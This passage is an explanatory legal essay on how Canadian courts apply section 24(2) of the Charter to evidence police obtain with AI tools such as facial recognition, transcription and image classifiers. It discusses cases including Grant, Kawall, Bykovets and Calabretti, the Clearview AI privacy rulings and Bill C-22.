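# Excluding AI-obtained evidence under section 24(2) of the Canadian Charter

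## The exclusion power and the AI tools police use

Under section 24(2) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a court excludes evidence that the authorities obtained by breaching a Charter right if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. The Charter has been part of the Constitution since 1982 and binds governments and their police. The judge or jury must reach a verdict without the excluded evidence, which often ends the case if that evidence was central to the prosecution. Carolino (2026), in *Ontario Court of Appeal acquits man of CSAEM offences*, reported one such case, in which the appeal court excluded evidence from a computer and acquitted a man accused of offences involving child sexual abuse and exploitation material.

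Canadian police now use software that matches faces, reads licence plates, transcribes recordings, sorts images and drafts reports. Courts have no separate exclusion rule for what these systems produce. They apply the same wording of section 24(2) to a face match or a machine transcript as to a knife or a confession.

### What the provision requires

Section 24(2) applies when a judge finds that evidence was "obtained in a manner that infringed or denied" a Charter right. Such evidence "shall be excluded if it is established" that admitting it, "having regard to all the circumstances", would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. The applicant must therefore establish a breach of their own Charter rights, a link between that breach and the evidence, and disrepute from its admission.

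The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 24(2)*, a chapter of the federal government's annotated guide to the Charter, stresses that a breach does not automatically exclude evidence, and the prosecution (the Crown) quite often loses the argument about the breach but keeps the evidence. However, because the provision uses the word "shall", a judge who finds that admitting the evidence would bring the administration of justice into disrepute must exclude it. The evidence must also be linked to the breach, but courts read "obtained in a manner" generously and do not require the breach to have caused the police to find the item.

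"Disrepute" is the hardest word in the test because its everyday meaning is misleading. In *R. v. Grant (D.)* (2009), which still governs the subject, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the term concerns the long-term integrity of the justice system and public confidence in it. An acquittal that follows exclusion may draw immediate criticism, but the judge must consider whether a reasonable person, informed of all the relevant circumstances and the values behind the Charter, would conclude that admitting the evidence would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. An older formula, which the Department of Justice guide still repeats, identifies this person with the average member of the community, "but only when that community's current mood is reasonable". This person would presumably know what a piece of police software does and how often it errs, which most of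 the public does not.

The majority in Grant also treated the exclusion power as forward-looking. The breach has already done its damage by the time of trial, and the judge's task is to prevent the court from adding to it by relying on the resulting evidence. The purpose is therefore neither to punish the police nor to compensate the accused. Police conduct matters a great deal to the outcome, but only because a court that used the evidence would appear to condone that conduct. A judge who excluded a facial recognition match only to deter a police force from buying bad software would be misusing the provision.

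Reasonable judges reach different results in these cases. In *R. v. Singer*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2026, two officers had found a man apparently asleep at the wheel of a truck in a residential driveway. They opened the door to wake him, smelled alcohol and demanded a breath sample. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language *Case in Brief* (2026), the majority found that opening the door was an unreasonable search but admitted the evidence because the police conduct was not particularly serious and seemed to reflect a reasonable misunderstanding of the law. Four of the nine judges would have dismissed the Crown's appeal and left the acquittal standing.

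### Who applies, and when

The accused makes the application and must prove the breach on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it more likely than not occurred. The accused must also prove disrepute. The burden can shift to the Crown on particular issues. For example, once an accused shows that the police denied access to a lawyer, the Crown must prove that the accused would have acted the same way after getting legal advice.

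Defence counsel should tell the Crown early that they will apply to exclude evidence, but the rule is flexible. In one Ontario case, the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should have heard an application even though the Crown had received no notice of it before trial. The judge's ruling on the application should be final, because the accused must know what evidence has been admitted to know what case there is to answer.

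The judge hears the application in a voir dire, a hearing held before or during the trial to decide whether evidence is admissible. If there is a jury, it does not attend. Officers testify about what they did and why, and counsel cross-examine them. *“Proactive Policing” and Your Charter Rights* (Lee, 2026) describes a recent voir dire in British Columbia. Police on a patrol aimed at drug activity had detained a person on the pretext of a parking problem. The judge found the detention arbitrary and the Crown conceded several further breaches, but the judge still admitted the evidence.

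AI evidence may also require a different kind of voir dire. *AI at Trial and on Appeal* (Neubauer and Thompson, 2025), a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario by a defence lawyer and an official of the province's criminal law division, sets out the general rule for novel technology: the trial judge must be satisfied at this hearing that the technique is reliable and that the other side can fairly challenge it. The party that wants to use the evidence bears the burden. So in a single case the Crown may have to prove that its software works, while the accused has to prove that the police broke the Charter in using it, and success on one issue does not settle the other.

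### The rights most likely to be at stake

Section 8 protects against unreasonable search or seizure, and applies where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy in the thing searched, such as the contents of a phone. Section 9 forbids arbitrary detention or imprisonment, and an officer who stops someone because of a poor computer match may breach it. Section 10(b) gives anyone arrested or detained the right to consult a lawyer without delay and to be told of that right. Section 7 forbids the state from depriving a person of life, liberty or security except in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice. The courts count the right to silence and the right to see the Crown's relevant material among these principles. Section 11(d) guarantees the presumption of innocence and a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal.

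Most arguments about AI will probably rely on section 8, since these systems do so much collecting and searching. Sections 7 and 11(d) mostly concern the fairness of the trial itself, and they fit less easily with section 24(2), which concerns how evidence was "obtained".

### From Collins to Grant

The Supreme Court of Canada set out its first full test for exclusion in *R. v. Collins* (1987). A drug squad officer in a British Columbia pub had grabbed Ruby Collins by the throat to stop her from swallowing whatever she was carrying, and she let go of a balloon of heroin. The majority ordered a new trial and grouped the relevant considerations into the fairness of the trial, the seriousness of the violation and the effect of exclusion on the repute of justice. Fairness mattered most. Heroin exists whether or not the police breach the Charter, so using it as evidence seldom made a trial unfair.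 A confession obtained through a breach was different because the accused had been made to supply the case against himself.

Ten years later, in *R. v. Stillman (W.W.D.)* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada extended that idea to bodily samples. The police had taken hair, cheek swabs and dental impressions without consent from a man who was later convicted of murder. The majority classed such samples as "conscriptive", meaning evidence that the state compels the accused to provide against himself, and held that using them would generally make a trial unfair. Courts then excluded such evidence almost automatically unless the Crown could show that the police had an independent source for it or would inevitably have found it.

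The rule was clear but crude. It put a roadside breath sample in the same class as a forcibly taken dental mould, and it fit poorly with section 24(2), which requires judges to consider all the circumstances. If the rule had survived, lawyers would probably now be arguing about whether the accused was compelled to supply a face captured by a street camera and converted into numbers.

R v Grant replaced the earlier test for excluding evidence under section 24(2). Three officers had confronted Donnohue Grant, aged eighteen, on a sidewalk. One stood in his path, told him to keep his hands in front of him and asked whether he was carrying anything he shouldn't. Grant admitted to having marijuana and a loaded revolver. The Supreme Court held that the police had detained him arbitrarily and had failed to tell him of his right to a lawyer. It still admitted the gun, partly because the law on detention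 had been so uncertain that the officers' mistake was understandable.

Under the Grant test a judge follows three lines of inquiry: how serious the state's breach was, how much it affected the accused's protected interests, and society's interest in a trial on the merits. The majority wrote that "No overarching rule governs how the balance is to be struck." Appeal courts defer considerably to a trial judge who has considered the right factors, but not to one who has left something out. In the Ontario computer case, as Carolino reported, the appeal court held that the judge should have counted a strip search in assessing how serious the breach was.

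### What Canadian police use

The most detailed public survey is the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Canada* (2026), current to June of that year. It describes AI adoption as growing but fragmented, with police well ahead of prosecutors and courts, and notes a general lack of openness about how widely AI is used.

Facial recognition has the most troubled history. These systems compare an image with a gallery, a database of known faces, and return possible matches. Police in Toronto, Vancouver, Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Halifax reportedly once used Clearview AI, an American service that had collected about three billion pictures from social media and other websites. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law, and the company stopped operating in the country. Police still use other facial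 recognition systems. York and Peel Regional Police, outside Toronto, use an Idemia system that searches faces, palm prints and fingerprints. The Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO Vancouver Roundtable Report* (2025) concluded that police interest in facial recognition and use of it appeared to be rising.

Speech and text tools are spreading faster, perhaps because they look like office software. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also does local policing in much of the country, uses AI for transcription and translation. *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (Nardi, 2026) describes a year-long pilot that began in July 2025 at eight detachments in British Columbia and two in Alberta. In the pilot, a transcription service automatically turns officers' body-camera audio into a draft incident report. Police in New Brunswick reportedly produce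 reports from body-camera recordings too. Since February 2026, Toronto has run a non-emergency line on which an AI service records and transcribes calls about thefts, minor collisions and noise.

Global News' *Need to do things differently*, on police in Alberta, has already reported a warning that text-generating software "starts filling in blanks" with words nobody spoke, a problem because courts pay close attention to exact wording.

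Other tools sort evidence or help with surveillance. The RCMP uses a program called Griffeye to pick out probable child sexual exploitation images and group them for a human to review. Toronto police have video software that labels vehicles by make and model. Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and convert the plates to text that police can check against lists. They are common enough that Ontario's privacy commissioner issued guidance on them in 2017 and revised it in 2024. The UBC AI & Criminal Justice Initiative's *AI & Policing* (2026) also lists social media monitoring, gunshot detection, data mining and probabilistic genotyping (software that estimates how likely it is that a DNA mixture includes a given person) among the tools Canadian forces use or are exploring.

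No statute specifically governs police AI tools in criminal proceedings. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact systems generally, lapsed after Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and the privacy bill the government introduced in June 2026 has no equivalent. Some police forces have written their own rules. Toronto has a published AI policy. Ottawa adopted one covering uses from facial recognition to transcribing incident reports (Helmer, 2026, *AI is coming to the Ottawa Police Service*), and London, Ontario, followed within weeks (Unpublished, 2026, *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*). Breaking a force's own policy is not in itself a Charter breach.

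That leaves the courts with the Charter, the common law of evidence and the Canada Evidence Act. Neubauer and Thompson doubt that these are adequate, because cases take years, lag behind the technology and depend on unusual facts. I think they are right about the delay, but until legislators act, a judge hearing a section 24(2) application may be the first person outside the police to examine how a particular system was used.

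### Gathering, leading, writing

An AI output is anything an AI system produces in an investigation, such as a candidate list, a transcript, a summary or a draft report. A lead is an AI output that the police use only to direct their investigation to a person, place or thing. The tendered evidence is the item the Crown asks the court to admit. This is sometimes the AI output itself, but in other cases the court never sees the AI output.

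Police may use AI to gather evidence. For example, they might run an image classifier over 400,000 pictures on a seized laptop, and the Crown might tender the sixty that the program flags. The program produced the flags, but the pictures were already on the laptop, and a judge can look at them and see what they are. If the police had no right to search the laptop, the accused has a strong complaint about privacy and hardly any about accuracy.

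Now suppose that AI supplies a lead to other evidence. A shop camera records a robbery, a facial recognition system returns twenty candidates from its gallery, and a detective picks the fourth. Officers stop him and find a gun in his jacket, which the Crown offers as evidence. If the stop was unlawful, the officers found the gun directly through the breach. In Grant, police learned of the revolver from answers Grant gave while unlawfully detained, so the Supreme Court treated it as derivative evidence, meaning evidence found by following up something learned through a breach. A bad match can undermine the justification for the stop, but it does not make the gun less reliable as evidence.

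In the remaining case, AI writes the evidence. For example, a model transcribes a recorded interview in which the speaker mumbles, and the Crown offers the transcript to show what he said. Any error by the model is then an error in the evidence itself. Whether the police breached anyone's rights is a separate question, because they may have made the recording lawfully. AI-drafted police reports also belong here, although a report seldom goes before the court as proof of its own contents. More often, the officer reads it before testifying or copies parts of it into the sworn application for a search warrant, and the model's wording reaches the judge that way.

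The category depends on how the police and the Crown use an output, so the same tool can fall under any of them. Officers may go to a warehouse because of a phone call transcript, and the Crown may use the same transcript as an exhibit a year later. A facial recognition match is usually a lead, but a prosecutor could try to present it to the jury as identification evidence. An accused who applies under section 24(2) therefore has to say which item the court should exclude. The court cannot exclude a candidate list that nobody has tendered, so the accused has to argue for excluding the evidence it led to, such as a gun.

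## When collecting evidence with AI breaches a Charter right

Section 24(2) applies only after a judge has found a breach of the Charter. If the police used a secretive or badly designed face-matching program without infringing the accused's rights, the accused must rely instead on the ordinary law of evidence. Most disputes about AI tools will therefore begin with section 8, which protects against unreasonable search or seizure, and many will be decided on that section. An arrest based on a false match raises section 9, which protects against arbitrary detention.

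### What counts as an unreasonable search

Judges first decide whether police conducted a search, and then whether that search breached section 8. In its summary of the Singer case, the Supreme Court of Canada explains that a search occurs when police intrude on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy, and that it may breach section 8 if the law did not authorise it or the police carried it out unreasonably. An analyst who compares one photograph with a million mugshots is therefore conducting a search under section 8 only if the person in the photograph had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the comparison could reveal.

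Whether a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy depends on four factors, which Law360 Canada's *Privacy debate* takes from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in R. v. Bykovets: the subject matter of the search, the claimant's interest in it, whether the claimant personally expected privacy, and whether that expectation was objectively reasonable. With AI tools, the main dispute is likely to be over the subject matter. The Crown will say that the police examined a photograph of a man standing in the street, while the defence will say that they examined his identity. Courts try to look past the physical object to what the police were really after. This helps the defence, but it does not settle whether the man could reasonably expect to stay unidentified.

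It also helps to consider each act in an investigation separately. In Singer, the officers could walk up the driveway to the truck without breaching anyone's rights, and the breach began when they opened the door. In a facial recognition case, an officer takes a photograph, the force stores it, an analyst compares it with a gallery of images, and someone passes a name to a detective. Any of these acts might be a search, and a ruling on one does not decide the others.

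Since Hunter v. Southam (1984), courts have presumed that a search without a warrant is unreasonable, so the Crown has to justify it. Under Collins, the heroin case, the Crown must show that the law authorised the search, that the law itself is reasonable, and that the police conducted the search in a reasonable manner. Because no statute specifically governs police AI tools, the Crown's safest source of authority for an intrusive one is probably a warrant. The Criminal Code lets a judge issue a "general warrant" for an investigative technique that would otherwise be an unreasonable search, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the technique will produce information about it.

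A warrant does not excuse everything the police do under it. For example, a warrant to search a laptop for forged invoices would hardly allow them to run an image classifier over every holiday photo on the disk to see what turns up.

The accuracy of the software has almost no bearing on whether there was a search. A face-matching program that is always right intrudes on anonymity more than one that is usually wrong. Accuracy matters later, when the judge asks whether the police acted reasonably. The nearest precedent is R. v. Chehil (2013), a case about a drug dog's sniff of a suitcase at an airport, in which the Supreme Court treated the reliability of the particular dog as relevant to what its signal could justify. A defence lawyer can ask similar questions about a program with an unknown error rate.

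AI tools that transcribe recordings or draft reports from body-camera audio seldom raise a section 8 issue of their own. Transcribing a lawfully recorded interview may introduce mistakes, but it is not a search. If officers needed a judge's authorisation to record a conversation and did not get it, the recording itself was the breach, and even a flawless transcript would not cure it.

### R v Kawall

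The leading Canadian case on facial recognition and section 8 has so far mostly concerned a photograph. In September 2020, a police officer in Ontario photographed Keenan Kawall in a parking lot. According to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, a national rights group that later joined the appeal, the officer had no basis for suspecting Kawall of anything and took the picture face to face to compile identifying information about him.

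About three weeks later, on September 27, a violent attack took place. A low-quality video showed two suspects, and the police identified one of them as Mr. Siddiqui. They connected the other man to the parking-lot photograph because he had "the same height and same hair" and they had evidence of him interacting with Siddiqui. The charges against both men included robbery, aggravated assault and assault with a weapon, according to *R v Siddiqui*, an Ontario Court of Justice ruling in the same prosecution. Kawall was also charged with attempted murder.

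In the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *R. v. Kawall* (2026), the police ran a photograph through facial recognition software to identify the suspect in an assault. The program returned 193 candidates. Someone then compared photographs by eye, chose Kawall and sent his identity to the officer investigating the assault. After further investigation, the police obtained a warrant to search Kawall's address for clothing matching what the suspect had worn.

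On this account, the software compared a photograph of Kawall with the gallery and found him, without having to recognise the attacker. The doubtful step was linking the man in the video to the man in the parking lot. That was a human judgement about height, hair and companions, so a more accurate program would have made no difference to it.

The candidate list was a lead that also went into the warrant application. Midway through the trial, Kawall asked the judge to excise, or strike, the photograph and the facial recognition results from the application, arguing that the officer had breached section 8 by taking the picture. He relied on Ontario Regulation 58/16 to show that the officer had acted wrongly.

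Ontario had adopted that regulation to address street checks, often called carding, in which police stop people they do not suspect of a crime and record their identities. The practice disproportionately affected Indigenous, Black and other racialized people. With some exceptions, the regulation barred officers from collecting identifying information from people without their informed consent. The province revoked it in 2024 and replaced it with a new one with the same name.

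The trial judge agreed that the officer had contravened the regulation but found no breach of section 8, holding that Kawall had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the photograph. The main reason was that the officer took it in a public space. The judge added that the officer had not taken it with facial recognition in mind, and that the place where Kawall stood "was the subject of multiple other video cameras".

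That finding explains how an officer can break a rule written to protect people from this kind of record-keeping without breaching the Charter. If there had been a search, the Crown would have struggled to argue that the law authorised what a regulation forbade. The judge never reached that question because, without a reasonable expectation of privacy, there was no search. Section 24(2) therefore did not apply.

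### The appeal

Kawall appealed, and on February 27, 2026, Associate Chief Justice Fairburn allowed the CCLA to take part, in a ruling that limited what the appeal could decide. Neither side had challenged the constitutionality of facial recognition. The trial had focused on the taking of the photograph, and the factual record was "far from complete" for a broad assessment of the technology.

The judge let the CCLA make submissions on the lawful and unlawful taking of photographs in public, and on how the availability of facial recognition might affect the section 8 analysis. Over the Crown's objection, she also let it address whether running an unlawfully obtained photograph through the software was itself a breach. She refused to let it argue that the technology worsens bias in policing, because there was no evidence of that in the case, Kawall had declined to pursue racial bias when the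 trial judge raised it, and the hearing was less than three weeks away. The CCLA could not rely on academic articles instead, because nobody had tested them in court.

A court is unlikely to find that a system can identify people across a city, or that it errs more often with some groups, based only on an article in a reputable journal. The accused has to call an expert or get the information from the police at trial, so that it can be tested before the judge. But the accused rarely has the vendor's documents, details of the image gallery's makeup or the money for an expert, so the breach is harder to prove than in a case about police opening a locked door.

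The court set the hearing for March 17, 2026, and the CCLA has confirmed that it appeared. The Court of Appeal seems not to have published its decision by early December.

The CCLA argued that the officer engaged in "technological carding" because police did not need to ask Kawall his name when they could get it later from his face. This is a persuasive reason to apply the regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's finding that the officer did not take the picture with facial recognition in mind. The appeal court could avoid this difficulty by considering what police could do with the photograph, regardless of this officer's intent.

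Even a complete win for Kawall might settle only when police can photograph a stranger, leaving open whether the mugshot gallery is lawful. Biometric Update's *Ontario privacy commissioner addresses police facial recognition mugshot programs* quotes guidance from early 2024 in which the commissioner noted that the lawfulness of facial recognition mugshot programs, including under the Charter, had yet to be addressed.

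### Does a face shown in public keep any privacy?

The Crown can argue that anyone who stands in a parking lot shows their face to everybody there. An officer may look at it, remember it and later look for it in a book of mugshots, and the software only does the same thing faster. On this argument, the face was never private, and the software's ability to search for it does not make it private.

Ontario's appeal court has accepted much of this reasoning for ordinary observation. Law Times' *Camera pointed at suspect's home not intrusion on reasonable expectation of privacy* reports its 2024 decision in R. v. Hoang, where police put up a pole on public property with a camera aimed at the front of a suspected drug trafficker's home. The court held that this was not a search.

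The argument leaves out the difference between being visible and being identified. The Supreme Court said in R. v. Spencer (2014) that anonymity is one form of the privacy that section 8 protects, and people are often anonymous in public. The other passengers on a crowded train can see a commuter without knowing her name, her employer or where she spent the weekend. In R. v. Jarvis (2019), about a teacher who secretly filmed students with a camera pen, the court held that people do not give up all privacy by going where others can see them. Jarvis concerned the crime of voyeurism, but the court drew on section 8 cases to decide it.

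The Supreme Court took the point further in Bykovets. Calgary police were investigating fraudulent online purchases from a liquor store, and they asked the company that processed the payments for the IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, behind the purchases. The company gave them two without a warrant. The police later used a court order to get the subscriber's name from the internet provider. By five votes to four, the Court held that asking for the addresses was itself a search. The majority reasoned that an IP address can lead the police to a person and to that person's online activity. It considered what the information tends to reveal when police combine it with other information, not only what it reveals alone.

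Facial recognition also converts a face into a string of numbers that reveals little until someone compares it with a database. Under the reasoning in Bykovets, a court should ask what that comparison can reveal. This is the best argument Canadian defendants have against police face searches, and it applies even if the photograph was not private when the officer took it.

The comparison with the IP address in Bykovets has limits, though. An IP address can expose years of reading, shopping and health worries, while a mugshot gallery gives the police a name and a record that they already hold, about someone they previously arrested or charged. The CCLA itself accepts that Ontario forces use facial recognition in a more limited way that does not let them identify just anyone in Canada. The four dissenting judges in Bykovets thought that an IP address revealed little by itself, and a court sympathetic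 to them could say the same of a match against police files. It therefore matters a great deal which gallery the police search. Searching a database of billions of social media pictures is much closer to what worried the majority, because it may link a stranger to friends, political activity and family photographs.

The Crown could also cite R. v. Tessling (2004). Police had used an aircraft with a heat-sensing camera to look for a marijuana operation inside a house, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search. The Court evaluated the camera as it then existed and refused to assume powers that later models might have. That reasoning helps the Crown against a defendant who speculates about future surveillance, but less against Kawall. Police already had facial recognition when the officer photographed him, and they used it on that photograph within weeks.

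The trial judge's point about the other cameras is weaker than it looks, because a camera over a shop door records a man's face without identifying him. The Supreme Court has also resisted the idea that people accept every form of state recording simply because recording is common. In R. v. Duarte (1990), it held that the risk of a friend repeating a conversation did not justify letting the police secretly record it without a judge's permission.

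In the Ontario Court of Justice case *R v Voong* (2018), police suspected that a man held several driver's licences obtained by fraud. People using some of the names on those licences had been charged with driving offences, released on bail and never returned to court. Police used facial recognition and photo-comparison technology on the photographs of licence applicants. Voong applied to exclude the photographs, arguing that using the technology violated section 8.

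Kawall did not hand over his picture, but licence applicants must give the government one to drive legally, and this difference could help either side. Applicants know that the province keeps the picture to check who they are, and a comparison that catches one person with several licences closely fits that purpose. But most presumably do not expect to join a permanent police line-up, and if police searched the licence database for a robbery suspect, the gallery would include millions of drivers who had never been charged with anything. A ruling for the Crown on licence fraud should not decide the robbery case, and a trial-level ruling in Voong would not bind other judges.

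The claim that people have no privacy interest in a face they show in public, even when software can search it, is too broad. Photographing someone on the street will often not be a search, and comparing the photograph with a modest gallery of mugshots may not be one either. Using software that can identify almost any passer-by and reveal their history probably is a search. Kawall's counsel challenged the photograph, which was harder to challenge than the face search, and that is one reason the record contains so little about the face search.

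Under any theory of public privacy, an accused can still rely only on a breach of his own rights. In Kawall's case the program returned 193 people, 192 of whom had been picked out of a police database in connection with an assault that no one alleged they had anything to do with. None of those 192 people was in court, and Kawall could not ask for exclusion on their behalf.

### Privacy statutes and Clearview AI

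Clearview AI is a good test of whether breaking a privacy statute breaches the Charter, because the company has repeatedly been found to have broken such statutes. A user uploads a picture of a face, and the software returns links to web pages where possible matches appeared. According to *Beyond BC*, the law firm BLG's account of the litigation, the privacy commissioners found in 2021 that Clearview had collected images without consent and that the exemption for "publicly available" information did not cover what it did. They recommended that it stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting images of people there and delete those it had.

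Clearview refused, the provincial commissioners issued binding orders, and the company went to court. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed its appeal on February 18, 2026, and the Court of Quebec also ruled against it that year. Alberta's appeal court ruled against Clearview on December 4 (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). Clearview had argued that provincial law did not apply to it because it had left the Canadian market in July 2020. The Alberta court disagreed, partly because Clearview had built a business that could not avoid collecting images of Albertans' faces.

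None of these rulings establishes that anyone's Charter rights were breached, partly because the provincial statutes bind private organisations, while the Charter binds governments. Compliance with the statutes depends on whether a company had consent and a reasonable purpose, while a section 8 claim depends on whether the state intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The statutes also cover much information, such as a name on a mailing list, that section 8 may not protect. As the British Columbia court observed, "The right to personal privacy is not coextensive with PIPA", the province's private-sector privacy act. A court can find that the company broke that act without deciding what a police officer may do with the product.

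In June 2021, the federal privacy commissioner found that the RCMP, which had a contract with Clearview, had broken the federal Privacy Act by collecting information from a company that had gathered it unlawfully. This comes closer to a Charter breach because the RCMP is part of the state, but the finding concerns only the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions. To establish a Charter breach, a person whom the RCMP identified through Clearview would have to show that the search of the database intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

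The statutory breach would help with that because privacy laws can shape what people reasonably expect. In Spencer, the Supreme Court found that the federal private-sector privacy law gave internet users reason to expect that their provider would not hand over their identity on a simple police request. Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta* describes an earlier Alberta decision in which the lower court read the "publicly available" exemption generously, to include pictures that people had deliberately posted, but still held that a reasonable person would not consider mass identification for profit an appropriate purpose. A defence lawyer could argue that people who post wedding photographs have not agreed to appear in a police gallery.

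If the judge accepts that there was a search, the illegality of the collection matters again when the Crown has to show lawful authority. The Crown would find it awkward to argue that the law authorised police to search an illegal collection.

### When a company does the scanning

Much automated searching now happens before the police know there is anything to look for. Cloud storage firms scan uploads for known images of child abuse, and banks use software to flag unusual transfers. The Charter does not bind these companies when they act on their own behalf, so an unreasonable scan by one of them does not breach section 8.

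A company can become an agent of the state, however, and then the Charter applies to what it does. The usual test comes from R. v. Broyles (1991), in which police arranged for a prisoner's friend to visit him and draw out admissions. The Supreme Court asked whether the exchange would have taken place in the same form and manner without the state's intervention. For private searches, courts similarly ask whether the company would have run the scan in the same way without the police.

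On that approach, a service that scans every upload under its own terms of use is probably acting privately, even if it reports what it finds. A legal duty to report should not by itself change that, as long as the company decides whether to look. But if a detective sends the company a suspect's photograph and asks it to search every customer's files for the suspect's face, the scan would not have happened without the detective. Arrangements will be harder to classify where a police force supplies the list of images against which a firm checks uploads, pays for the scanning software, or agrees with the firm on which accounts to prioritise. The more the police choose the target, timing or method, the stronger the case for state action.

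Officers also act for the state when they receive and examine the results. In R. v. Buhay (2003), security guards at a bus depot opened a rented locker, found marijuana, put it back and called the police, who opened the locker again and took the drugs without a warrant. The guards were not state agents, but the Supreme Court held that the police had breached section 8 and that the trial judge was entitled to exclude the marijuana. A private search does not remove the owner's expectation of privacy against the state. If a scanner flags a file that no employee has opened, an officer who opens it may be the first person to see the contents, so the case for getting a warrant beforehand is strong. Similarly, in Bykovets, the police request for IP addresses was a search even though the payment company gave them up willingly.

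Some private recordings involve very little state action. Law360 Canada's *EVIDENCE* (2026) describes a complainant who used a voice memo app to record two conversations with the man she later accused of sexual assault. She made the recordings before she went to the police, then voluntarily uploaded copies for them. The trial judge dismissed the man's application to exclude the recordings under sections 7 and 8, and he appealed his convictions on that issue alone. He would have had a much better argument if the police had asked her to make the recordings, or if she had left an AI note-taker running at an officer's suggestion.

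### Material from foreign police

Canadian police could also receive a face match from an agency abroad that works under looser rules. In R. v. Hape (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Charter generally does not apply to investigations in other countries, even when Canadian officers take part. The British Columbia Court of Appeal applied that rule to recordings in R. v. Calabretti, decided on May 29, 2026.

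Mach (2026), in *Charter does not apply to evidence RCMP secured from California police*, describes the case of Martino Calabretti. An undercover California officer, known as Sgt. X, posed as a drug dealer from 2015 and secretly recorded his conversations with Calabretti. In 2016 the officer agreed to help the RCMP, gave them his recordings and introduced Calabretti to two undercover Canadian officers. The RCMP used the recordings to get a wiretap, which helped lead to an arrest in 2018. The trial judge convicted Calabretti of trafficking in MDMA and MDA and of conspiracy to import cocaine.

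Calabretti argued that Sgt. X had become an agent of the RCMP, that the recordings may have broken California law and that using them made his trial unfair. Hill (2026) explains in *B.C. drug appeal limns fragility of Charter rights* that the appeal court did not need to decide whether Sgt. X was an agent. Even if he was, the Charter would apply only if California had consented to the application of Canadian law or if the investigation had clearly violated international law or fundamental human rights. Doubt about whether California law allowed the recordings was not enough.

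The court also rejected the claim of unfairness under sections 7 and 11(d). Canadian police would generally need a judge's authorisation to record someone this way, but a court excludes evidence gathered abroad only when using it would be unfair enough to damage the integrity of Canadian justice. Calabretti had spoken voluntarily, nobody had shown the recordings to be unreliable, and the RCMP had not acted in bad faith. Receiving the recordings in Canada was not a new seizure, so section 8 did not apply to the handover either.

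If a foreign force runs a Canadian suspect's photograph through Clearview and emails the RCMP a name, Calabretti suggests that the suspect will struggle to show a breach in either the search abroad or the receipt of the email. His position is stronger if the RCMP asked for the search, although under Hape a request alone does not extend the Charter to another country. It is stronger still if Canadian officers obtained a foreign data set and ran their own software on it in Canada. Calabretti concerned recordings that officers could simply listen to, whereas a search in Canada for a person's face or movements could reveal something that nobody had extracted before.

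Calabretti's lawyer has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case. The court's public file, *Martino Calabretti v. His Majesty the King* (2026), lists two proposed questions: whether to reconsider *Hape*, and whether to modify or clarify the *Broyles* test. The application went to the judges on November 2, and the file showed no decision as of November 6. If the court takes the case, its answer on who counts as a state agent could affect company scanning as well as foreign police.

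### Bill C-22

Parliament may soon change the powers that courts have to assess. Bill C-22 concerns police and intelligence access to electronic data. As passed by the House of Commons, the Parliament of Canada's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026) would amend the Criminal Code under the heading "Timely Access to Data and Information", as well as the law on cooperation with other countries in criminal cases. According to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026), the House completed committee study, report stage and third reading on June 18. The bill would let police compel disclosure of a subscriber's identity on reasonable grounds to suspect, a lower standard than the reasonable grounds to believe needed for most search warrants. Hill adds that it would require service providers to keep some user metadata, the records of who contacted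 whom and when, for up to a year.

The bill is not yet law. Geist (2026) reported in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that a Senate committee adopted 11 amendments in late November, including a requirement that obligations on providers be "necessary and proportionate", but defeated a proposal to limit retention to data that companies already collect. The full Senate passed the amended bill on December 3 by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, and sent it back to the House (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). The government supported eight of the committee's amendments but opposed the necessity and proportionality requirement.

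If it passes, C-22 will make some section 8 arguments harder for the accused, because the Crown can point to a statute that authorises the police to obtain the data. The accused could still argue that the statute is unreasonable, or that the police went beyond it. A company that keeps a year of metadata for its own billing is acting privately, but compulsory retention may even strengthen an argument about state action, because the company would not have kept the data without the state's requirement. Police would also want to use software to search a year of records on millions of people.

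## The link between the breach and the evidence

The words "obtained in a manner" in section 24(2) require a link between the breach and the tendered evidence. Without one, the judge does not consider whether admitting the evidence would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. In *Exclusion of Evidence*, a textbook chapter for criminal lawyers, Asma and Gourlay (2023) explain that the link may be causal, temporal or contextual, as long as it is not too remote. They add that a complaint about anything other than how the police acquired the evidence belongs under section 24(1), the Charter's general remedy provision. An accused who complains that the police lost the logs of a facial recognition search would have to seek a remedy under that provision.

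### Cause, time and context

The rule dates from *R. v. Strachan* (1988). Police searching Strachan's apartment for drugs under a warrant arrested him and refused to let him call a lawyer until they had the scene under control. The refusal did not help them find the marijuana, but the Supreme Court held that section 24(2) still applied. Department of Justice Canada explains that under a strict causal test, the section would not have covered much of the physical evidence that police find after denying someone a lawyer.

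Judges now look at the whole chain of events. In *R. v. Beaver* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada adopted a summary from *R. v. Mack* (2014), which says that the breach and the discovery of the evidence must belong to the same transaction or course of conduct, and that the connection "may be temporal, contextual, causal, or a combination of the three". A causal connection exists if the breach gave the police something that led them to the evidence. A temporal connection depends on how close together the events were, and a contextual connection depends on whether they were part of the same dealings between the police and the accused.

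A connection in time or context can be enough. The blog NZ Criminal Law (2022) highlights *R. v. Tim* (2022), in which officers unlawfully searched a man and his car and then carried out another search that was lawful on its own. The Supreme Court linked that search to the earlier ones by time and context, without finding that they had caused it.

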